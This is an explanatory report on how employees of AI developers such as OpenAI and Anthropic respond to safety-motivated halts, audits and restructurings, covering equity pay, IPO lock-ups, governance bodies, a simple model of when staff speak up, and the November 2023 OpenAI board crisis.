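# How staff at AI developers respond to safety-motivated halts, audits and restructuring

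## What staff at AI developers own and who can order a safety change

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were both founded with a stated concern for safety. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories are parts of much larger technology companies. Many staff at these developers think the technology could do great harm, and many own shares in their employer. Developers sometimes stop work on a model, let outsiders examine it or reorganise themselves, citing safety. Management can announce such a change over staff objections, but it needs staff to carry it out.

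Staff have responded in opposite ways. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days, after pressure from investors and staff. The staff held valuable shares, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Yet in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI down. A wish to protect the value of their shares does not easily explain the 2026 letter, and a commitment to putting safety first does not easily explain the 2023 threat if the board acted for safety reasons, which people still dispute.

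### Halts, audits and restructurings

A halt, which news reports usually call a pause, is a temporary stop to the training, testing, internal use or release of a model. It can be unilateral, by one company, or coordinated among several. In April 2026 Anthropic unilaterally kept its Claude Mythos model from general release because internal tests had shown that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, which reprints an NPR report, the company released a model of the same class in June with extra safeguards and still limits the original to selected partners.

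In an external audit, people whom a company does not employ examine its models, records or safety practices. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) audited Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Some assessors, usually called embedded evaluators, have continuing access inside a company.

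A restructuring changes a company's teams and duties, who controls it, or its legal form. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under its vice president of research. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

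All of these count as safety-motivated changes when the company's stated purpose is to reduce the risk from its systems. The stated purpose may not be the real one, and people sometimes disagree about what changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in the same month as the merger. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An employee who objected to that reorganisation might have been defending safety against a change that management presented as good for safety.

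Employees may also oppose a halt or an audit for safety reasons. An engineer may think that a unilateral halt hands the lead to a less careful rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a version of this argument, writing that holding back may place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A security specialist may oppose an audit because each outsider given deep access could leak or steal a model. A sincere objection can still be wrong, and an employee may raise a valid one because it is convenient. Opposition to a particular measure is therefore poor evidence of how much an employee cares about safety.

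### From grant to sale

Employees of AI developers receive a salary and usually some claim on the company's shares, commonly through restricted stock units or options. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price. If the strike price is $10 and the share is worth $50, the holder gains $40 by exercising the option, but must first have the $10 and often money for tax. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* finds no single standard award in OpenAI's hiring materials, so individual contracts may differ a good deal.

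Employees gain ownership of promised shares gradually, a process called vesting. Many technology companies spread it over four years, with a "cliff" at the end of the first year, before which nothing vests. Suppose an engineer, Nadia, joins an unlisted AI developer in January 2024 with a promise of 20,000 shares on those terms. If she leaves in December 2024, she gets none. If she stays, she gains 5,000 at once in January 2025 and has 10,000 by January 2026.

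At that point Nadia owns shares she cannot sell on any exchange. She can sell them through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors or the company buy shares from staff. Suppose the company holds one early in 2026, pays $50 a share, and lets people with two years' service sell a fifth of their shares. Nadia sells 2,000 shares for $100,000 before tax.

Anthropic set similar terms in 2025. It offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI has let staff sell more. Its October 2025 sale was open to people who had held their shares for two years, and more than 600 current and former employees took part. The company had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, The Decoder's *OpenAI's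 internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports. OpenAI ran another sale, of about $7 billion, in the summer of 2026. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, reports that OpenAI bought these shares with its own funds, whereas outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares in the previous two sales. OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing, so its staff still depend on sales whose timing and terms the company largely sets.

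Suppose Nadia's company lists its shares in January 2027 at $80. By then 15,000 of her shares have vested, of which she has sold 2,000, and another 5,000 have yet to vest. A listing creates a public market, but staff usually cannot sell freely at first. Under a lock-up, insiders agree to sell few or none of their shares for a period, so that heavy selling does not push the price down. The usual period is 180 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), though large companies have begun to release shares in stages instead.

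When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and they may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. From then on, most of them must use a preset trading plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Under such a plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the US rule that governs it, the employee fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The rule requires at least 30 days between plan and sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a schedule from an earlier version of the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In that schedule, the release dates for all insiders run well into 2027.

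If Nadia's employer adopts Anthropic's percentages and applies them to her 13,000 vested shares, she can sell 1,300 on the first day, 4,550 after the first results, and the remaining 7,150 only under a plan. Her last 5,000 shares vest in January 2028 if she still works there.

By the evening after the listing, Nadia has sold 1,300 shares. If she resigns, she forfeits her 5,000 unvested shares, worth $400,000 at the listing price. If she stays and the price falls by a quarter, the 16,700 shares she holds or expects lose $334,000 in value, and her trading plan prevents her from selling quickly to limit the loss. Both potential losses are part of her firm-specific stake, meaning whatever an employee would lose if the company did badly or if they left it. The stake also includes status and knowledge that no other employer would value. Because the trading plan stops staff from trading on what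 they hear at work, executives can speak to them more openly about matters that would move the share price, including a coming safety halt.

### Who can order a change

Executives make most decisions about training and release, and they can halt either without anyone's approval. The companies differ in who can force executives to order a halt or prevent them from ordering one.

OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it does not have the sole right to remove them. At the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the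 shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over a release. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in Delaware News (2025), it can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) ranks this as the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The published terms cover model releases but do not expressly mention training runs, so an order to stop one would more naturally come from the executives or the board.

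It is unclear whether the committee would defy management. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who followed the restructuring closely, doubted in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that four part-time directors would hold out against commercial pressure. The Foundation's board also overlaps heavily with the Group's, and Altman sits on both. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is an exception because he only observes the Group's board and has no vote there. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee on the same footing as Kolter. His appointment makes the committee more expert and somewhat more independent, but its members may still give way to commercial pressure.

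Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It also doesn't set strategy or run the company from day to day, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus. If the trust wanted a halt, it would have to work through its directors and replace them if they refused. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the filing.

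A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder questions, including the election of the remaining directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that the seven founders decide together how to cast that vote, and that any four of them are enough. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders to reverse a costly halt, though they can sell their shares and bring the price down.

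Unusually, Anthropic has a separate class of shares that gives employees other than the founders a vote on limited questions but no claim on profits. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and adds that each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity. According to the NPR report, they would do this by dissolving the trust, which requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". No such dispute has become public so far. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the delay of Mythos partly to agreement between the trust and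 the founders, at a time when they felt they were ahead of their rivals.

Google DeepMind has no comparable body above it. It is a division within Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its own chief executive, Google's management or Alphabet's board can order a halt. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control roughly half of all votes through shares that carry ten votes each. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and controls a majority of the votes, so nobody inside the company can impose a halt on him. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Staff at both companies own shares that trade daily and whose price depends on advertising and much else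 besides AI, so a halt should threaten their wealth less than it would at a company that sells only AI.

Regulators can act against all four companies, but mostly after the fact. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. Johnston summarised the duty for Fortune (2026) as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Breaches can bring fines of millions of dollars, which is little compared with these companies' revenue. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger formal powers. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. In the United States, the federal government tests new models before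 release only if developers volunteer them.

### Exit, voice and resistance

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is going wrong: members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyal members delay leaving, which gives voice more time to work. The option of exit also strengthens voice, because managers listen more to people who could plausibly go elsewhere. The OpenAI letter of 2023 carried weight because its signatories threatened to leave. Jacob Coxon used his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to his written charge that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Amodei answered with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's founders had themselves chosen exit, leaving OpenAI to build a company that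 more clearly put safety first.

Resistance here means acts by staff intended to prevent, delay, weaken or reverse a change, which makes it different from exit and voice. Staff resist if they keep a training run going after an order to stop, withhold records from an auditor, or organise colleagues to threaten a walkout unless management drops its plan. An engineer who tells a meeting that the case for a halt looks weak, but then shuts the run down on schedule, has used voice without resisting.

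Sandy Piderit, in *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence* (2000), argued that the word "resistance" lets managers dismiss reasonable objections as obstruction. She distinguished what employees believe about a change from what they feel about it and what they intend to do, and pointed out that these often conflict. A researcher can think a halt is justified and intend to carry it out, yet dread what it will do to a year's work. Jeffrey Ford, Laurie Ford and Angelo D'Amelio, in *Resistance to Change: The Rest of the Story* (2008), argued that managers who break promises or explain a change badly help to produce the reaction they then blame on their staff, and that an objection may contain information that would improve the plan. Their warning matters especially when the objectors are safety researchers, whose job is to find faults.

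Silence is even harder to classify, because an employee who says nothing about a halt may agree with it, not care, or fear losing their job and unvested shares.

### What counts as evidence

A signed letter shows how many people were willing to sign it, but little about why. Some sign because they agree, and others because their whole team has signed and a missing name would stand out. A very high proportion of signatures can therefore reflect either strong agreement or strong pressure.

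Leaked messages are useful because their writers were addressing colleagues rather than the public. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) relied on internal messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, to describe a dispute inside OpenAI. But somebody chose which messages to pass on, and contented employees rarely leak. A few people with strong views can also write most of the messages in a channel that thousands read without posting.

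People who leave give something up, so a departure is stronger evidence of their views than a statement, but the reasons are often unclear. Coxon gave his reasons in public. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left just after the company merged its safety and research teams, but the timing alone does not show that he objected to the merger. Departing staff may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, so the public record leans towards those who were free to speak or willing to take the risk.

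Testimony under oath is good evidence of facts that a witness would be foolish to misstate, such as the roughly $30 billion of OpenAI shares that its president, Greg Brockman, told a court he owns. It is weaker evidence of motives, because witnesses answer the questions that lawyers ask, often years later and with an interest in the outcome. An anonymous survey could reach employees who don't sign public statements, leak or resign, if enough of them reply and trust that they will stay anonymous. Even then, it would not show whether employees who say they favour a halt would give up anything for one.

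## How company shares affect willingness to accept a halt

Staff who own shares in an AI developer bear part of the cost if a halt makes the company less valuable. Some observers therefore expect them to resist halts. Their argument has four premises:

1. Staff hold much of their wealth in one company.
2. A halt lowers the value of that company.
3. Staff weigh their loss against the safety that the halt brings.
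4. Staff can act on the result in ways that affect the decision.

Even if all four are true, staff will resist only if they think the loss outweighs the safety benefit. An engineer may accept a large loss if they think a model could kill many people, but may object to even a small one if they think the danger is imaginary. In the NPR report that HeadTopics reprints, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita suggested that the money at stake could influence how Anthropic's staff make decisions about risk. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Both were making predictions and cited nothing that staff had done.

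### How much staff own

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gives an unusually clear view of staff wealth because the company's prospectus disclosed how many shares it had promised to employees. The company sold shares to investors at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reports that the shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the sale price, after falling to $75.61 during the day.

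At the end of September, Anthropic had outstanding options on 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplies the 2.8 billion shares by $83 to reach $232.5 billion, then divides by 5,300 employees to reach nearly $44 million each. Exercising the options would cost an average of $2.91 a share, which lowers the total by only about $5 billion. The total excludes shares that employees already own. It probably includes some options held by former employees, so the average per current employee is rough.

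The $232.5 billion excludes the seven founders' shares, according to both Expansión's *La salida a bolsa de Anthropic generará nuevos multimillonarios* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. Each founder holds roughly 230 to 240 million shares. Including these shares would raise the average from $44 million to about $70 million.

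Few employees own shares worth close to either average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 5,100 hold more than $1 million. If Hill is right, the median holding is a little over $10 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees hold more than $1 million, but it counts only vested shares and assumes a lower company value. Both firms relied on models because the filing does not disclose individual holdings. Even so, shares must make up most of many employees' wealth. Anthropic advertised an administrative job in May 2024 at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity, and someone on that salary would need more than 50 years to earn $10 million.

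Much of this wealth also depends on staff staying at the company. At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. According to NDTV Profit, the stock units would not yet have met their service condition on the day of the listing. On these figures, staff would forfeit roughly three-fifths of the $232 billion if they all left at once. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report, relays a CNN interview in which Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what leaving would cost them.

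Some staff have already sold part of their holdings. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total. Current and former employees were among the sellers. At the listing price seven months later, the same shares would have been worth nearly $15 billion, which may have encouraged colleagues to keep theirs. It is not known how many staff sold the 10% of their holdings that the lock-up released on the first day of trading.

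The founders, who have the most say over a halt, must wait longer. According to Financial Express, they can generally sell up to 29% of their covered holdings from about May 2027 and the rest from about November. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei did sell 3.37 million shares for over $280 million around the time of the listing. His sale equals about a seventh of the 23.65 million shares that existing holders sold in the offering, so he probably sold them there, at $83. He kept more than 98% of his stake.

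The first premise therefore holds for most of Anthropic's staff and probably for many at OpenAI. It applies less to staff at Google and Meta, who can sell vested shares on the stock market.

### Whether a halt lowers the share price

A halt delays the revenue from a new model and gives rivals time to win customers. A delay of a few weeks should cost shareholders little by itself, because investors in these companies are mostly paying for profits many years away. Losing a technical lead could cost them far more. A coordinated halt, which stops rivals too, should therefore hurt shareholders less than a unilateral halt of the same length. A halt can also raise the value of a company if it prevents an accident that would have led to lawsuits, lost customers and strict regulation.

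Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and the company halted some of its training in August. On 29 September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would be a rise of about 64% in six months. This is rough evidence that a halt need not ruin a developer.

The August halt may still have hurt shareholders. The $1.4 trillion was OpenAI's asking price, and investors may pay less. Revenue, new models and the general demand for AI shares can also change a great deal in six months, so comparing March with September would not reveal a loss caused by the halt. If the halt lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, for example, the company would otherwise have been worth about $1.47 trillion. A halt may also make a developer more attractive to investors, because it often means that a model has turned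 out more capable than the developer expected.

A better test would compare the share price just before and just after the announcement of an unexpected halt, and subtract the movement of similar shares over the same days. Anthropic now has the daily share price this requires, but OpenAI does not. In Anthropic's first week of trading, its share price fell 16% between the first day's close and 24 November, during a technology sell-off in which Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had its worst week since 2008. Without the subtraction, a halt announced in those days could have been blamed for a fall that had other causes.

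Investors may also have allowed for halts already. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence in their safety. The company's filing included 93 pages on risks, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. If buyers at $83 believed the promise, the price already reflected some chance of delay, and a short halt should lower it only slightly. A long unilateral halt could let a rival pull ahead, so the claim that a halt lowers a company's value is plausible for long unilateral halts but doubtful for brief ones. No good measurement exists for either.

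Employees act on how they expect a halt to affect the share price, and their expectations may be wrong. An employee who overestimates the loss has the same reason to object as one who estimates it correctly.

### When an employee speaks up

A simple model shows how shares and fear of punishment combine. Let L be the loss an employee expects on her unsold shares if the halt happens, and B the dollar value she places on the risk it removes. Let q be the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and c the personal cost of speaking, such as a missed promotion or a lost job. A halt leaves her better off by B − L. Supporting it openly therefore gains her q(B − L) on average and costs her c, so she does it if q(B − L) > c. She opposes the halt openly if q(L − B) > c, and otherwise stays silent.

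Suppose Lena, an engineer at a listed developer, owns $4 million of its shares and expects that a halt would lower their price by 10%. If the rules let her sell 10% of her shares at once and she does, she keeps $3.6 million in shares and would lose $360,000 in a halt. If they let her sell half and she does, she would lose $200,000. She must sell before she learns of the halt, because trading on unannounced news of it would be insider trading.

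Suppose also that q is 10% and c is $20,000. Lena then speaks only if B and L differ by more than c/q, which is $200,000. The table shows what she does at different values of B, and includes a case in which she has half as much influence.

| Shares sold beforehand | q | L | Opposes openly | Stays silent | Supports openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $360,000 | B below $160,000 | B from $160,000 to $560,000 | B above $560,000 |
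| 50% | 10% | $200,000 | never | B up to $400,000 | B above $400,000 |
| 10% | 5% | $360,000 | never | B up to $760,000 | B above $760,000 |

Selling more shares in advance makes Lena less likely to oppose the halt and more likely to support it. Having less influence makes her less likely to do either, because L and B count for less as q falls while c stays the same. Fear of punishment can therefore silence people on both sides. If q is 5%, the chance of saving $360,000 is worth only $18,000 to Lena, which is less than c. She would not speak against the halt even if she thought it did no good at all, and management could easily mistake her silence for consent.

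Employees usually take a greater personal risk when they disagree with executives, whether by criticising a halt that executives have ordered or by asking for one while executives are racing towards a release. They can also risk their shares, as when a departing employee could lose vested equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement. Acting as a group lowers the personal risk, since a company cannot easily punish hundreds of people, and raises the chance of success. OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, when a pending tender offer gave many of them something to lose.

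B is harder to estimate than L. Suppose Lena would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, which values her life at $10 million. A halt would then have to lower her chance of dying by 3.6 percentage points to be worth $360,000 to her for her own survival alone. Few people would expect that much from a halt of a few weeks. If she supports the halt despite the loss, she must care a good deal about other people or think the halt will lead to something larger, such as an agreement among developers. A unilateral halt may remove little risk if rivals carry on, while a coordinated one can increase B and reduce L. An employee could therefore consistently oppose a unilateral halt and ask for a coordinated one.

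Richer employees may be willing to give up more dollars for the same reduction in risk. A 10% fall costs someone with $100 million far more than it costs Lena, but it leaves them with $90 million and probably doesn't change how they live. At Anthropic, the people with the largest holdings are also likely to include many of those most worried about AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. They also received the cheapest options, at an average exercise price of 52 cents for those granted through 2023. The company then grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300, so at least four-fifths of the staff joined after 2024. If large shareholders at Anthropic turned out to favour halts, the beliefs they joined with might explain it better than their shares.

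Some people would also speak up when the model predicts they will stay silent. They may feel that keeping quiet is dishonest, or want their name on the record. More than 1,100 people signed the letter of July 2026, though each could expect to make very little difference alone.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic. In September Altman said the company had delayed its plans, and it cited safety. The delay did not stop any training, but it imposed a cost on staff for a stated safety reason, so their response would help show whether they act to protect their shares. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, since OpenAI expects to raise $30 billion privately and can afford to wait.

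The delay meant staff missed a chance to sell their shares, but they may not have lost money. If OpenAI had listed in the autumn, its share price might have fallen, as Anthropic's did. SpaceX listed in June, and its shares dropped below their offer price after about a month.

Tender offers had already given OpenAI staff part of what a listing would have provided. The company's buyback of about $7 billion took place in the summer, before Altman announced the delay, so it was not offered to compensate staff for the delay. Anthropic's schedule made up to 316 million shares eligible for sale on the first day of trading, worth about $26 billion at $83 a share, although that figure also covers directors, former employees and some other holders. An individual employee can nevertheless sell a larger fraction of their shares in a tender offer than on the first day of a listing. Under the $30 million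 limit of OpenAI's October 2025 sale, an eligible employee with $100 million in shares could have sold up to 30% of them, compared with 10% on Anthropic's first day.

OpenAI's staff do not appear to have protested publicly over the delay to the listing. If fear of losing money reliably produced resistance, a protest would have been likely, since a postponed listing affects shareholders directly and its safety benefit is hard to see. The absence of one counts only slightly against the argument, because many staff had just been able to sell shares, the reported valuation was rising, and Altman had spoken of a delay, not a cancellation. Employees who disliked the decision also had no obvious way to reverse it, which means a low q in the model.

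### Stock options and silence about fraud

Researchers have studied the effect of shares on candour most closely in cases of accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that misstated their accounts gave ordinary employees more stock options, and whether those options kept employees quiet. They identified misreporting through shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 companies, with 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to Columbia Business School (2016). They compared these companies with the others in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation.

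During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in the comparison group. They had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began, and granted 1.67% after it came to light. Posner (2016) also reports that accused companies where no employee blew the whistle granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those where one did. The first figure is 78% higher, but that percentage measures the difference in the size of the grants, not a reduction in whistleblowing.

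The pattern is consistent with stock options discouraging employees from reporting fraud, but other explanations also fit. Fast-growing companies may grant many options and also have loyal, optimistic staff who suspect nothing. The data also omit undiscovered frauds, which may be the ones employees kept quietest about. Call and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was "circumstantial" because they could not observe why employees spoke or stayed silent. Sloan (2016) agreed in a published discussion of the paper and called the evidence puzzling in several respects.

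The effect of shares may depend on how soon holders can sell them. An experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared managers who held restricted stock with managers who could sell freely. Those who could sell freely were less willing to report wrongdoing. Holders who cannot sell soon may care more about what the company will be worth once the wrongdoing becomes known.

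In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft under revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave 211 participants a case of fraud and varied when their options would vest and whether the options were in profit. Among people whose options were about to vest, those with profitable options were more willing to report the fraud than those with worthless ones. One explanation is that they wanted to stop the damage before it grew. Another is that they meant to sell first. In support of the second explanation, half of the participants who held options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud and had the chance. Both experiments measured what people said they would do in a hypothetical case.

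Staff at an AI developer are in a similar position in some respects. They may know of a danger that investors don't know about, disclosing it may lower the share price, and the person who speaks up faces the consequences alone. Their holdings are also large compared with those in the 2016 study. In the companies where nobody blew the whistle, ordinary employees held options on an average of 6.14% of the shares. Anthropic's outstanding options, including those held by executives other than the founders, cover nearly 10% of its shares, even when the total number of shares includes every option and stock unit.

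The differences between fraud and a halt are at least as important as the similarities. Fraud is illegal and leaves a record that an investigator can check, while the case for a halt usually rests on a disputed forecast about a lawful activity. An employee can support a halt in a meeting without reporting anyone to the authorities. Accounting fraud mostly harms investors, whereas staff who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to harm themselves and their families too, which gives them a reason to speak up that a bookkeeper at a fraudulent company lacks. The fraud research makes it more plausible that shares discourage some employees from raising concerns, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers would oppose a halt, or how large a loss would lead them to oppose it.

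### Shares that staff have sold or pledged

Selling shares can make people freer to speak. An employee with $10 million in the bank can lose their job, or every remaining share, and still be comfortable. In the model, past sales reduce L, and savings make most punishments easier to bear, which reduces c. A listing may therefore make staff more willing to speak up, even though it makes them rich. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* summarises earlier research which found that employees of private companies were less likely to blow the whistle than employees of public ones, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

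The effect depends on how many of their shares people have sold. An Anthropic employee who sold the full 10% on the first day still has 90% of their holding tied to the company. Paper wealth may also lead people to buy expensive houses or borrow against their shares, and someone with a large loan could be less able to bear a fall in the share price than before the listing.

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and time, and some staff have promised shares to charity. The founders have said they will give away 80% of theirs, although nothing obliges them to. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company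 matches one to one.

An employee who has pledged shares no longer loses money personally when those shares fall. Suppose Lena worked at Anthropic, had joined before the cut-off date, and pledged half of her $4 million in vested shares. She would keep $2 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $200,000. If the company made its contribution in shares, her chosen charities would expect $8 million, and the same fall would cost them $800,000. If she cares about what the money would do, she now has more reason to want a high share price. She might believe that the donations would save more lives than the halt. A pledge is good evidence that an employee is not mainly interested in personal wealth, but it does not remove the financial reason to oppose a halt.

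### Changing how staff are paid

A developer can make it easier for staff to accept a halt by letting them sell shares on dates that do not depend on releasing a model. Anthropic's published schedule does this. Its dates follow financial results or fall a set number of days after the listing, and some of the later ones have a calendar deadline in case the results come late. A halt therefore cannot keep staff from selling, though it can lower the price they get. An unlisted company could do something similar by committing to regular tender offers and promising not to cancel one because training has stopped.

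Spreading sales over time gives further protection against a short halt, but little if a long halt lowers the price permanently. Suppose Lena sells her remaining $3.6 million of shares in eight equal parts, one each quarter, and a halt lowers the price by 10% for a single quarter. She loses $45,000, instead of the $360,000 she would lose by selling everything that quarter. The preset plans that Anthropic requires for most later sales suit gradual selling, though staff who use them cannot respond quickly to a fall in price. The plans also prevent the quick sale that many participants in the experiment by Scheetz and colleagues said they would make.

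Letting staff sell more shares early would reduce L whether the halt is long or short. It would also give employees less reason to stay, and companies pay in shares partly to keep them. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, managers who could sell their shares freely were less willing to report wrongdoing. If that result carries over to AI, early sales would make staff less opposed to halts but also less concerned about the company's long-term future.

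A company could instead promise to compensate staff for any fall in the value of their shares after a halt. Covering a 10% fall for all of Anthropic's employees would cost about $23 billion at the listing price, and someone would have to estimate how much of the fall the halt had caused. If the company paid too much, staff would profit from halts, and their support would become as suspect as their opposition. A cheaper version would protect only the people who judge whether a model is safe, because their advice matters most. The company could pay them more in cash and less in shares, so that the decision they recommend has little effect on their own finances.

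Outside scrutiny may also limit the harm from staff owning shares. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies manipulated their reported earnings more when they increased ordinary employees' option pay, mostly by changing real business activities rather than accounting estimates. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense. If the same holds for safety decisions, it would matter less whether the people who ran the tests own shares when an auditor can see the results.

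## Mass threats to resign: OpenAI in November 2023

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's board acted for safety in November 2023, and on whether employees revolted to protect a pending share sale. It is therefore unclear whether the revolt was a case of staff putting money ahead of safety.

### From dismissal to return

At the time, a nonprofit board directly controlled OpenAI's business, an arrangement the company later changed. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

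On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They announced the decision on Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.

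Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get both men rehired. Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified in October 2025 that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

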